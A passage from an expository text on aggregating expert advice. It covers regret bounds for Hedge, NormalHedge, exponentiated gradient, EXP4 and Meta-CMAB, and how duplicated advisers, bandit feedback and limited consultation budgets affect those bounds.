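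The bound on the aggregator's regret increases with each change of leader. For 5,000 questions and ten advisers, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the regret at 76 when the benchmark never changes and at 357 when it may change four times. These figures assume the best settings of η and α, and the best α depends on how often the leader changes, which the aggregator can rarely know.

### Advisers who answer only some questions

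Most people on the forecasting website skip most questions. If the aggregator counted a skipped question as zero loss, people would gain weight by not answering. If it instead used each person's average loss, people who answered only easy questions would look skilled.

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues solve both problems by treating the advisers who are present as if they were the whole group. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Carl 0.2, and Carl skips a question.

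1. The aggregator rescales the weights of those present, giving Ana 0.625 and Ben 0.375. Ana says 80% and Ben 40%, so it publishes 65%.
2. The event happens. Using Bayes' rule, the aggregator multiplies Ana's weight by 0.8/0.65 and Ben's by 0.4/0.65.
3. Ana now has 0.615 and Ben 0.185. Together they still have 0.8, and Carl keeps his 0.2.

Carl ends up with the same weight as if he had forecast 65%. An absent adviser is treated as having copied the combined forecast, so skipping a question neither raises nor lowers an adviser's weight, and those who answer gain weight only by doing better than the combined forecast on that question. Under logarithmic loss with equal starting weights, the guarantee then applies to each adviser over the questions that adviser answered, and the aggregator's total loss on those questions exceeds the adviser's by at most ln N.

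### Clones and starting weights

Suppose that 20 of 21 advisers are clones, who always give the same forecast, and one works alone. With equal starting weights and a learning rate of 0.5, the lone adviser outweighs the clones together only when

exp(0.5 × lead) > 20, or lead > (ln 20)/0.5 = 6.0

where the lead is each clone's total loss minus the lone adviser's. If the lone adviser's loss is lower by 0.05 a week, this takes 120 weeks. If the two sides are equally accurate, the clones keep about 95% of the weight indefinitely, because the update responds only to differences in loss. The aggregator still satisfies its regret bound, which does not mention duplicated advice.

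The remedy is to divide the starting weight by group. The lone adviser gets one half and each clone one fortieth, so any lead is then enough for the lone adviser to outweigh the clones combined. In Freund and Schapire's bound, the term (ln N)/η becomes (1/η) × ln(1/starting weight), where the starting weight for a set of equally good advisers is their combined weight. The term falls from 6.1 to 1.4 for the lone adviser and rises from 0.1 to 1.4 for the clones. The aggregator's guarantee is therefore slightly weaker if the clones turn out to be right, but much stronger if they turn out to be wrong.

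This requires knowing the groups beforehand. If the aggregator later learns that 20 accounts belong to one person, it can recompute every weight from the corrected starting weights and the stored losses. For near-clones the same division works approximately, though within a group the update will still give more weight to whoever has been slightly better or luckier.

### Bounds that depend on the share of good advisers

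Copying does less harm when the copied adviser is good. Littlestone and Warmuth had already shown that if k of the N advisers each make at most m mistakes, log N in their bound becomes log(N/k). This term depends only on the share of good advisers, so copying every adviser ten times leaves the bound unchanged. For Hedge, the corresponding bound compares the aggregator with the worst adviser in the top fraction ε, such as the hundredth-best of 1,000 when ε is 0.1. The term ln N becomes ln(1/ε), but the aggregator gets the full benefit only if it chooses the learning rate for that particular ε.

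*A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm* (Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, 2009) introduced NormalHedge, an algorithm that does not require choosing a learning rate. It first calculates a value R for each adviser, equal to the aggregator's total loss minus the adviser's total loss.

1. Replace any negative R with zero.
2. Find the number c for which the average of exp(R²/2c) over all advisers equals e, about 2.72.
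3. Make each adviser's weight proportional to (R/c) × exp(R²/2c).

The regret against the top fraction ε of advisers grows as √(T ln(1/ε)), plus a term in ln²N that does not grow with T. This holds for every ε at once. An adviser whose total loss is higher than the aggregator's gets no weight. If the lone adviser beats the 20 clones on the first question, the clones get no weight on the second, and they regain it only when their total loss is below the aggregator's.

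In a simulation with 126 distinct actions over 32,768 rounds, Chaudhuri and colleagues copied every action equally often. NormalHedge's regret stayed exactly the same however many copies they made. Two older algorithms, whose settings depended on the nominal number of actions, did worse with more copies when several actions were good, and better when only one was. Because every action was copied equally, the experiment tests the effect of badly chosen settings but doesn't test what happens when one group of advisers adds copies of itself.

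Chernov and Vovk (2010), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, eliminated N altogether, with a regret of at most

2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T

Chernov and Vovk call 1/ε the effective number of experts. It measures how rare good advisers are and, unlike the effective number n/[1 + (n − 1)r], does not depend on the correlation of errors. Their bound applies even to infinitely many advisers, such as every possible setting of a forecasting model, but it is weak for an ordinary panel. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 questions, it allows a regret of 1,003, while Hedge with a falling learning rate guarantees a regret of at most 373 against the best of 1,000 advisers. Chernov and Vovk's bound is smaller than Hedge's only with more than about 10²¹ advisers.

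Later work tightened such bounds for easy sequences. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) replaces T with a measure of the good advisers' losses, so the regret is small when they rarely lose much. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) replaces T with a weighted sum of squared differences between the advisers' losses and the aggregator's, so weeks in which everyone loses the same amount add nothing to the bound.

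### From the best adviser to the best combination

All these methods reward an adviser for a low individual loss, so they aim at the best single adviser (or a good group). They can miss most of the benefit of combining advisers. Faye, for example, is less accurate than Dana and Eli but should get the largest weight. Over a long record, Hedge reduces her weight to almost zero, leaving an error variance between 0.9 and 1 instead of 0.5625.

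The two pundits who always say 90% and 10% show how much harm this can do. Suppose the event happens in 55 of the first 100 weeks, an ordinary result for a fair coin. The first pundit's total loss is 37 and the second's is 45. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first pundit then has 98% of the weight, and the published forecast is 89%. If the true chance is one half, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the equal average.

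Exponentiated gradient, which Kivinen and Warmuth introduced, changes what the aggregator rewards. Let xᵢ be adviser i's forecast, ŷ the combined forecast and y the outcome. For squared loss, the aggregator multiplies each weight by

exp(−2η(ŷ − y)xᵢ)

and rescales. The exponent contains the slope of the combined loss with respect to that adviser's weight. If the combined forecast is 20°C and the temperature turns out to be 21°C, an adviser who said 25°C gains on one who said 20.5°C, despite being much less accurate, because the combination needed to move up.

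For the pundits, exponentiated gradient makes the same first update as Hedge. The combined forecast is 50%, the event happens, and the weights become 60% and 40%, which raises the forecast to 58%. If the next event doesn't happen, Hedge returns to 50%, while exponentiated gradient goes to 49% because it responds to the larger error, 58 points instead of 50. As the forecast moves further from 50%, a surprise pushes it back harder and a confirmation pushes it on less. At a forecast of 89%, a surprise moves the weights nearly eight times as strongly as a confirmation. Under Hedge, surprises and confirmations always count equally, so nothing stops the forecast from drifting away from 50%.

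The guarantee holds because the loss is convex. A convex loss lies above its tangent, so the aggregator's excess loss over any fixed combination is at most the excess measured along the tangent. The loss along the tangent is a weighted sum of the advisers' scores, and Hedge's bound applies to those scores. These scores can differ by up to 2 on one question for probability forecasts, so the regret against the best fixed combination is at most √(2T ln N) with a well-chosen η.

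This bound is much weaker than the 2 ln N bound for squared loss against the best single adviser. With 300 advisers and 5,000 questions, it is 239 instead of 11.4. Whether the harder target is worthwhile depends on how much combining advisers reduces the loss. Over 5,000 evenly split questions, each pundit has a loss of 2,050, and their average has a loss of 1,250. Exponentiated gradient guarantees a loss of at most 1,333, far below either pundit's loss. But with ten similar advisers and 500 questions, its guaranteed regret is 0.096 per question, and combining them may reduce the loss by less than that.

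The weights can also follow a combination that changes over time. In *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, Herbster and Warmuth (2001) move the weights back into a suitable region after each update so that they can recover when conditions change.

Online regression is the other main way to approach the best combination. After every outcome, the aggregator refits the least-squares weights to the whole record, usually shrinking them at first. Once the record is much longer than N questions, estimating the weights adds about N/t of the best combination's error variance at question t. The total added error over T questions grows as N ln T. This grows more slowly with T than the √T in the bound for exponentiated gradient, but it is proportional to N rather than √(ln N). Regression is therefore better suited to a few advisers with a long, stable record, and exponentiated gradient to a large pool.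 Regression can also give an adviser like Hugo a negative weight, which exponentiated gradient in this form cannot.

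## Following the best advisers while testing alternatives

Hedge and the other methods that update weights after each outcome need full feedback. Under bandit feedback, as with the doctor who can give each patient only one treatment, advisers who recommended a different treatment get no score. To find out whether their advice is better, the doctor has to follow it with some patients.

### When exploration is needed

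Suppose Ana and Ben recommend different treatments for every patient. Ana's treatments work 60% of the time and Ben's 70%, but the doctor doesn't know this. The doctor follows each of them once, and after that follows whoever has the higher success rate. There is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that Ana's first treatment works and Ben's fails. Ben's success rate is then 0%, and Ana's can never fall that low, so the doctor never follows Ben again. Over the next 1,000 patients, about 100 fewer recover than if the doctor had followed Ben. More data about Ana can't correct the mistake, because the doctor needs more data about Ben.

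Under full feedback, the doctor would see what both treatments would have done for each patient, and Ben would eventually overtake Ana. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that the regret from following the leader then stops growing, provided each option's average loss stays fixed. The same is true if the doctor sees only one outcome per patient but can give one treatment and observe the effect of another. Bandit feedback is harder because the doctor can learn about a treatment only by giving it to someone.

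A simple remedy is a trial period. The doctor follows each adviser for a fixed number of patients and then keeps to the one with the better record. Seldin splits the cost into the loss during the trial and the loss afterwards if the trial picks the wrong adviser. For Ana and Ben, with 1,000 patients in total, the approximate figures are:

| Patients per adviser in the trial | Chance of picking Ana | Expected recoveries lost |
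|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 32 |
| 50 | 15% | 18 |
| 100 | 7% | 15 |
| 200 | 2% | 21 |

The best length depends on the gap between Ana and Ben, which the doctor doesn't know beforehand. Most methods therefore explore less as evidence accumulates, instead of stopping on a fixed date.

### Treating each adviser as an arm

The most direct method treats each adviser as one lever of a slot machine. The aggregator picks an adviser, takes the recommended action, and updates the adviser's record. Abels and colleagues call this method Meta-MAB, where MAB stands for "multi-armed bandit", and run it with Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933.

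Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each adviser's true success rate. For every decision, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and follows the adviser with the highest draw. After s successes and f failures, the usual choice is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, which is wide at first and narrows as the record grows. After the unlucky start in the example, the doctor still has a one in six chance of following Ben for the third patient. That chance shrinks only if Ana's treatments keep working or Ben's keep failing.

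This method needs only one adviser's opinion per decision, which is useful when advice costs money. It also produces an easy-to-read success rate for each adviser. But it learns slowly with a large panel, because only the adviser the doctor follows gets credit or blame, even if forty advisers recommended the treatment the doctor gave. With 300 advisers and 5,000 decisions, each adviser gets fewer than 17 trials on average.

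The best guarantee for this approach is regret of order √(NT) for N advisers and T decisions, regardless of the number of actions. Thompson sampling comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

### EXP4

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire developed EXP4, which adapts Hedge to bandit feedback. It uses each outcome to update the weight of every adviser who gave the chosen action some probability.

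1. Each adviser assigns probabilities to the actions. An adviser who simply names one action gives it a probability of 1.
2. The aggregator averages these probabilities, using the advisers' weights.
3. It draws an action at random from the mixture and observes the loss.
4. It divides the loss by the probability with which it chose that action. The result is the action's estimated loss, and every other action gets an estimate of zero.
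5. It charges each adviser the estimated loss times the probability that the adviser gave to the chosen action, multiplies the adviser's weight by exp(−η × charge), and rescales.

In this example, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the aggregator draws treatment A, which fails with a loss of 1. The estimated loss is 1/0.6 = 1.67.

| | Weight | A | B | C | Charge | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
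| Ana | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.47 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Carl | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Mixture | | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |

Dividing the loss by the action's probability corrects for how often the aggregator tries each action. If A is certain to fail and the aggregator tries it 60% of the time, it records a loss of 1.67 on those tries and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 1. Without the division, advisers would accumulate more loss simply because the aggregator took their recommended actions more often.

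The correction makes the estimates noisy. If the aggregator draws an action that had a 1% chance and it fails, the estimated loss is 100. In general, the squared estimate for an action with probability p averages up to 1/p. The regret bound, however, weights each action's squared estimate by p, so each action contributes at most 1 and K actions contribute at most K. Seldin calls this step "the bandit magic". Under full feedback the corresponding total is at most 1. The bound is

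regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηKT/2

and the best η gives √(2KT ln N). For 300 advisers, three treatments and 5,000 decisions this is 414, or 0.083 per decision, compared with 119 for Hedge under full feedback. Treating each adviser as an arm gives √(NT) = 1,225 before any constants. The ranking reverses when a few advisers choose among many actions, because √(NT) doesn't depend on K.

Like Hedge, EXP4 is designed only to perform nearly as well as the best single adviser. The version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* also assumes that all recommendations are fixed in advance, which rules out advisers who learn from the outcomes.

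### The best possible rate

For years nobody knew whether EXP4's rate could be improved. Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, studied an aggregator that can consult only some of the advisers each time. When it can consult them all, Kale's result gives a regret of order

√(KT ln(N/K))

for N larger than K. The algorithm replaces exponential weights with weights that fall more slowly as losses grow. With 300 advisers and three actions, the new rate is about 10% below √(KT ln N). With 100 actions it is less than half, because ln 3 is much smaller than ln 300.

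These comparisons ignore constants, which matter for panels of ordinary size. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) proves an explicit version of the bound, 2√(eKT(2 + ln(N/K))). When there are at least as many advisers as actions, this can be smaller than √(2KT ln N) only with more than about 50,000 advisers. These figures therefore give little practical reason to switch from EXP4, though the constants may be looser than necessary.

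In 2016 Seldin and Lugosi proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below order √(KT ln N / ln K), and conjectured that this lower rate was achievable. In November 2025 Chase, Ito and Mehalel refuted the conjecture in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. They constructed a hard case to prove that Kale's rate is the best possible.

1. Divide the actions into about K/2 pairs, and the advisers into the same number of batches. Advisers in a batch recommend only actions from their own pair, and exactly one action in each pair is right each time.
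2. Every adviser guesses at random except one, hidden in one of the batches, who is right with probability ½ + ε.
3. When the aggregator takes an action, it can score the whole batch, because a wrong action means that the other one in the pair was right. It learns nothing about the other batches.
4. A batch has about 2N/K advisers. Telling whether one of them has skill or only luck takes about ln(N/K)/ε² decisions, so searching all the batches takes about K ln(N/K)/ε².
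5. Until the search succeeds, the aggregator loses about ε per decision relative to the hidden adviser. If ε is about √(K ln(N/K)/T), the search lasts for the whole run, and the total regret is about εT = √(KT ln(N/K)).

Ito had already proved this bound for aggregators that must choose before seeing the current advice, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved it under a slightly stricter limit on what the aggregator sees. Removing these limits required changing the hard case so that each batch repeats the same advice until the aggregator takes one of that batch's actions. The aggregator therefore can't learn anything from a batch it isn't testing.

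Chase and colleagues assume T is at least of order K ln(2N/K). In shorter runs, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, so no method is guaranteed to learn anything useful. With fewer advisers than actions, the best rate is √(NT), which an aggregator can achieve by treating each adviser as an arm.

### When advisers recommend similar things

The worst case assumes strong disagreement, but real advisers often recommend much the same thing. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*, measure how much recommendations differ in one round by their chi-squared capacity. Let qᵢ(a) be the probability that adviser i gives to action a, and let m(a) = Σᵢ τᵢqᵢ(a) be the mixture under some weights τ. The spread of the recommendations around the mixture is

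Q(τ) = Σᵢ τᵢ Σₐ (qᵢ(a) − m(a))² / m(a)

and the capacity C is the highest value that Q can approach for any weights. It is zero if all the recommendations are identical, and it can't exceed the smaller of K and N, minus one.

If each adviser names a single action, the capacity is the number of different actions named, minus one. Three hundred doctors who all name the same treatment have a capacity of 0. If they split between two treatments, the capacity is 1, whatever the size of each group.

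Probabilistic advice gives values in between. If Ana gives treatments A and B probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Ben gives them 40% and 60%, an equally weighted mixture gives each treatment 50%, and C is 0.04. More generally, suppose there are N advisers and N actions. Each adviser has a different favourite action, chooses it with probability ε, and otherwise picks at random from all N actions. The capacity is then ε²(N − 1).

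For recommendations that stay the same from round to round, EXP4's regret is at most

2√(eCT ln N) or 2 ln N, whichever is larger.

Over 5,000 decisions, this bound is 39 for Ana and Ben, compared with 118 from EXP4's general bound. If their probabilities move to 55% and 45%, it falls to 19. The part that grows with T shrinks to zero as the recommendations converge. The 2 ln N term remains, although the actual regret is zero when all advisers recommend the same thing.

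EXP4's charges show why the regret falls. If the weights are equal and A fails, Ana's charge is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and Ben's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Only the difference between the charges affects the weights, and here it is 0.4, compared with 2 if each adviser had been certain. The noise in the comparison is therefore a fifth as large. The true difference between the advisers' expected losses is also a fifth as large, so EXP4 takes about as long to rank them as it would if they were certain, but following the wrong one in the meantime adds a fifth as much regret.

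Treating each adviser as an arm doesn't have this advantage. The success or failure of a treatment is as noisy as before, but the difference between the advisers is a fifth as large, so ranking them takes about 25 times as many trials. Eldowa and colleagues prove a related result for an aggregator that receives only the average loss of the adviser it follows, and not the action drawn or its loss. For some groups of advisers, the worst-case regret is still of order √(NT) in a long enough run, even as the capacity approaches zero.

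An older index adds up the highest probability that any adviser gives to each action. It is 1.2 for Ana and Ben and never falls below 1, so bounds that use it can't approach zero. In *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023) instead added up the difference between the highest and lowest probability for each action, which gives 0.4. This produced the first bound for EXP4 that can approach zero, but the new index can still be much larger than the capacity. If eleven advisers each spread their probability evenly over ten of eleven actions, and each leaves out a different one, every action has a lowest probability of zero. The 2023 index is then 1.1, the same as the older one, while the capacity is only 0.1.

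When recommendations change from case to case, the main term becomes 2√(e ln N × ΣCₜ), where Cₜ is the capacity at decision t. Decisions on which everyone agrees add nothing to the sum. If 300 advisers split between two treatments in 500 of 5,000 cases and agree in the rest, the full bound is about 190 instead of 414. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues combined capacity with Kale's smaller logarithm, for a regret of order

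√( ΣCₜ × (1 + ln(N / max(C̄, 1))) )

plus a term of order ln N, where C̄ is the average capacity.

The regret can be much lower if one adviser is better than all the others by a steady margin Δ. Eldowa and colleagues show that EXP4 with a suitable learning rate then has regret of order C × ln T × ln(NT)/Δ, which grows far more slowly than √T.

Low capacity helps keep regret low, but that is not a reason to choose advisers who think alike. If all the advisers are clones, there is nothing to learn about whom to follow, so the regret is zero. But the effective number of advisers is one, and averaging their advice removes none of the error. Similar advice, which makes it easier to learn whom to follow, often occurs with shared error, which makes combining advice less useful. They are still different, because advisers may agree when they are all right. Capacity depends only on what the advisers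 recommend, so the aggregator can calculate it before the outcome is known.

### Meta-CMAB

Abels and colleagues designed Meta-CMAB to compete with the best combination of advisers instead of the best single one. In a contextual multi-armed bandit (CMAB), the aggregator sees some information about each action before choosing. In Meta-CMAB, this information is a vector **x** of N estimates of the action's value, one from each adviser.

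1. From past decisions, the aggregator computes V = λ**I** + Σ **xx**ᵀ and Y = Σ r**x**. Here **x** is the advice about the action it took each time, r is the reward, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the result.
2. The weights are θ = V⁻¹Y. This is ridge regression of the rewards on the advice.
3. For each action now available, the estimated value is θ·**x** and the uncertainty is **x**ᵀV⁻¹**x**.
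4. If any action's uncertainty is above a threshold, the aggregator takes the most uncertain action. Otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value.
5. It observes the reward and updates V and Y.

The matrix V records how the advisers' estimates vary together. The weights therefore reflect overlap as well as accuracy, much as the best weights for a known covariance matrix do. Ridge regression splits one weight equally among clones, which prevents double counting. It can also give a negative weight to an adviser who is usually wrong.

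The uncertainty is higher when the pattern of advice is unfamiliar. Suppose two advisers both gave the chosen action a value of 0.7 in each of the last 20 decisions, and λ is 1. For another action that both rate at 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.05. For an action that one rates at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, it is 0.34. The aggregator has no data on which adviser is more accurate when they disagree, so it may take the action to get some. It would also explore if two advisers who normally disagree suddenly agreed. Abels and colleagues argue that such a change may mean one adviser has learned something new.

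The following table shows the drawback of the wider search. D is the best adviser's largest error about the value of any action, and d is that of the best linear combination. EXP4-IX is a variant of EXP4 that limits very large charges. The rates leave out constants and, for Meta-CMAB, some logarithmic factors.

| Method | Cost of learning | Permanent shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser as arm | √(NT ln T) | D × T |
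| EXP4-IX | √(KT ln N) | D × T |
| Meta-CMAB | √(NT ln K) | d × √N × T |

Meta-CMAB has to learn N weights, so its bound grows with √N instead of √(ln N). The bound also multiplies d by √N, although d is never larger than D. With 16 advisers, Meta-CMAB has the better guarantee in a long run only if the best combination's largest error is less than a quarter of the best adviser's. The theory alone therefore doesn't show that Meta-CMAB is the better choice for a large panel.

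### Tests with simulated and human advisers

Abels and colleagues compared the methods on simulated panels of 4 to 128 advisers choosing among 4 to 128 actions, over 10 to 10,000 decisions. In one version of the simulation, every action had a value between 0 and 1, so choosing at random earned about 0.5. In the other, one action earned 1 and the rest earned nothing. An error level set the quality of the advice. In the first version, advice was perfect at an error level of 0, pure noise at 0.5, and the exact reverse of the truth at 1.

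They tested three kinds of group. In homogeneous groups all advisers had about the same error level. In heterogeneous groups, error levels were spread evenly from 0.2 up to as much as 1. Polarised groups had two clusters, with correlated advice within each cluster and no correlation between them. For four advisers in two equal clusters and a correlation of p, the matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
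| 1 | 1 | p | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | p | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | p |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | p | 1 |

To correlate opinions within a cluster, each adviser repeated the cluster's shared view with probability p and otherwise gave their own opinion, with p set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Two advisers share a view only when both repeat it, so their correlation would be closer to p² than to the intended p. For example, it would be about 0.25 when the intended figure was 0.5.

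Meta-CMAB earned the highest average reward. It was clearly ahead after ten decisions, and after about a hundred it typically beat the best single adviser. EXP4-IX and the adviser-as-arm method earned rewards about halfway between those of random choice and Meta-CMAB, though over short runs the adviser-as-arm method did little better than chance. Meta-CMAB failed only when every adviser gave pure noise.

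When every adviser beat chance, equal weighting nearly matched or beat Meta-CMAB, and it came close to the best possible result when the actions had graded values. When some advisers were worse than chance, Meta-CMAB did much better than equal weighting on graded values because it could reverse their advice. EXP4-IX and the adviser-as-arm method can't use negative weights, so the experimenters gave both an inverted copy of every adviser. The copies helped when advisers were bad, but otherwise they doubled the panel with useless members and slowed learning, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to those two methods when all the advisers were good.

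Heterogeneous groups helped all three learning methods, which could find the unusually good advisers and exploit the unusually bad ones. Polarisation lowered the rewards of Meta-CMAB and equal weighting. If eight advisers, each with an error variance of 1, form two equal clusters, then by the variance formula, raising the error correlation within clusters from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the error variance of the equal average from 0.16 to 0.46. The adviser-as-arm method was unaffected because it never combines advice. EXP4-IX did slightly better in polarised groups because advisers who agree are easier to learn about.

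Adding advisers to the panel improved Meta-CMAB, which had more errors to cancel against each other, but hurt the adviser-as-arm method, which had more advisers to test.

The human tests used three existing data sets of answers from online workers. For each trial, the researchers picked four people at random, kept the questions that all four had answered, and ran the methods on ten random orderings of those questions.

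| Task | Options | Questions per group | Source of the "true" answer | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile real or fake? | 2 | about 250 | a fifth person | Meta-CMAB |
| How relevant is this web page to a topic? | 3 | about 30 | a fifth person | Meta-CMAB |
| Which emotion is strongest in this picture? | 6 | 20 | the data set | Equal weighting |

Meta-CMAB beat EXP4-IX and the adviser-as-arm method on all three tasks, and beat the best of the four people on two of them. In the emotion task, where it came second, the advisers were similar in skill and better than chance, conditions that suit a plain average.

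Using a fifth person's answers weakens the other two results. The data sets had no true answer for many smiles and web pages, so the methods learned to predict another worker's opinion. If most people mistake a certain kind of fake smile for a real one, the fifth person probably does too, and an adviser who recognizes it as fake loses weight. Equal weighting won on the only task that didn't need a fifth person's answers.

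The smile task is also a poor test of exploration. It has only two options, so a wrong answer reveals the right one and the aggregator effectively gets full feedback. Meta-CMAB's success there is better evidence for combining advice than for its method of exploring.

### Advisers whose skill depends on the question

All of these methods give an adviser the same weight for every kind of question. A cardiologist may deserve most of the weight for heart patients but little for skin complaints. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) adapts the weights to features of the case, such as a patient's age or type of symptom.

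They first considered learning from the most similar past cases. But the aggregator then has to decide how many cases to include, and features unrelated to the advisers' skill can make the wrong cases look similar. Their preferred method, the expertise tree, uses the record to determine which features matter. It starts with one learner for all cases, which can be EXP4 or Meta-CMAB, and evaluates splitting the cases at various values of each feature.

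1. For each possible split, train a separate learner on each side.
2. Estimate the average reward that each learner's choices would have earned on its past cases. For each case, multiply the reward by the probability that the learner would have taken the same action, and divide by the probability with which the aggregator actually took it. This is the same correction that EXP4 uses.
3. Multiply each side's average by its number of cases and add the two results. Split only if the sum is higher than the total for a single learner.
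4. If several splits pass, make the one with the highest sum, and then look for further splits within each part.

Suppose a single learner would have averaged 0.65 over 100 patients, for a total of 65. Separate learners average 0.75 on the 40 patients under 60 and 0.62 on the 60 older patients, for a total of 30 + 37.2 = 67.2. Because this total is higher, the tree splits by age, and an adviser can then have different weights for younger and older patients.

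Abels and colleagues report that expertise trees gave the best results of the methods they tested and took an acceptable amount of computing time. To limit that time, they consider only a fixed number of split points per feature. In a faster version, they extend the existing tree after each case instead of rebuilding it.

The rule sets no minimum margin for accepting a split, so a split can pass by luck, just as the adviser with the best record in a large pool has usually been lucky. Each split also leaves fewer cases for each learner, so a tree with eight equal branches learns each set of weights from only an eighth of the record. Such a tree suits an aggregator with many decisions and advisers who differ sharply by type of case.

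## Choosing which advisers to ask

EXP4 scores only the action taken, but it still needs every adviser's recommendation before each decision, which is often unrealistic. A hospital can't ask a hundred specialists about every patient, and a company may not have the computing power to run all its forecasting models every hour.

Blanchard (2023), in *Prediction with expert advice under budget constraints*, distinguishes the high cost of consulting an adviser before an event from the possibly lower cost of finding out afterwards how well that adviser would have done. For example, a stock picker who charges for next month's forecast might give away last month's.

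### Hearing M of N advisers

*Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) adapts exponential weights to an aggregator that receives advice from only M of N advisers on each question.

1. Give each adviser a weight proportional to exp(−η × estimated total loss). The estimates start at zero.
2. Draw one adviser with probability equal to weight, and follow that adviser.
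3. Draw M − 1 of the others at random, with equal chances, and hear their advice too.
4. After the outcome, divide the loss of each adviser heard by the chance of hearing that adviser, which is q + (1 − q)(M − 1)/(N − 1) for an adviser with weight q.
5. Add the results to the estimated totals. Everyone else's total stays the same.

Suppose the aggregator asks 5 of 100 advisers. It has a 13.6% chance of asking Ana, whose weight is 0.10, and a 4.1% chance of asking Ben, whose weight is 0.001. If it asks both and each has a loss of 0.5, it divides each loss by the adviser's chance of being asked, which gives estimated losses of 3.7 for Ana and 12.1 for Ben. As with EXP4, each adviser's estimates average out to the true loss.

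The four extra advisers don't affect the current decision. The aggregator consults them only to improve its records. Because it draws them with equal probability, the loss it records for any adviser is at most (N − 1)/(M − 1) times the true loss, or about 25 times here. There is no such limit when M = 1.

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

2√((N/M) × T ln N)

so hearing M advisers instead of all N multiplies the bound by √(N/M). For 100 advisers:

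| Advisers heard per question | Multiplier | Bound over 5,000 questions | Questions needed for a bound of 0.1 per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3,035 | 184,000 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1,357 | 36,800 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 679 | 9,200 |
| 100 | 1 | 303 | 1,840 |

Someone who always says 50% has a total squared loss of 1,250 over 5,000 questions, so the first two bounds guarantee nothing useful in a run of that length. In the last column, the number of questions times the number of advisers heard per question is always about 184,000. By this bound, hearing more advisers per question reduces the number of questions needed but not the total number of consultations.

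*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) proves that no method can improve the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. It also considers an aggregator that can buy any number of observations at price c each. Over a long run, the aggregator's regret, including fees, is of order (cN ln N)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

The best choice of M depends on this price, as the table's bound shows. If each consultation costs 0.01, a hundredth of the largest possible loss, consulting five advisers on each of 5,000 questions costs 250 in fees, and adding the regret bound gives a total of 1,607. The total is 1,460 with ten advisers and 1,679 with twenty. Over 40,000 questions, the best number is only about five, because the aggregator has more questions to learn from.

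Costs rise if the advisers' skill depends on the type of question. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) considers d types that must be learned separately, each from about T/d of the T questions. The total cost is then d^(1/3) times what it would be with a single type, so eight types double it.

Kale extended limited advice to bandit feedback. The aggregator divides the advisers into groups of M, draws one group according to its total weight, hears only that group, and uses EXP4's correction. With N advisers, K actions and T decisions, the regret is at most √(2 × min(K, M) × (N/M) × T ln N), which is close to the best possible. If M is no larger than K, M cancels out, so hearing more advisers doesn't improve the bound. Each adviser may recommend a different action, and the aggregator sees the result of only one action. With 100 advisers, three treatments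 and 5,000 decisions, the bound is 2,146 if the doctor hears one or three advisers per decision, and 831 if the doctor hears twenty.

### One adviser at a time, or two together

Saad and Blanchard (2021), in *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice*, found that consulting two advisers instead of one can change how fast the aggregator learns. In their setup, the aggregator consults advisers over T training questions, fixes a combination, and then faces a new question. Its excess error is its expected loss on that question minus the best adviser's expected loss.

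If the aggregator hears one adviser per training question, no method can guarantee that its excess error shrinks faster than about 1/√T, where T is the number of training questions. If it hears two advisers on each question and averages two in the final forecast, the excess error can shrink like 1/T, apart from a logarithmic factor. With a hundred times as many questions, the excess error falls by a factor of about 10 at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

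The faster rate requires the training questions and the new one to be independent draws from the same distribution, so advisers can't improve or get worse. It also requires a loss that doesn't change too steeply and is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Squared loss meets these two conditions when forecasts and outcomes have a limited range. Counting right and wrong votes doesn't, because averaging two votes lacks the benefit that averaging two forecasts has under squared loss.

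An aggregator that consults advisers one at a time can learn how often each errs, but not whether they err together. Saad and Blanchard's proof uses two advisers who each answer 0 or 1 when the truth is always 0. One is wrong slightly less than half the time, and the other slightly more than half. Whenever the better adviser is wrong, the other is wrong too.

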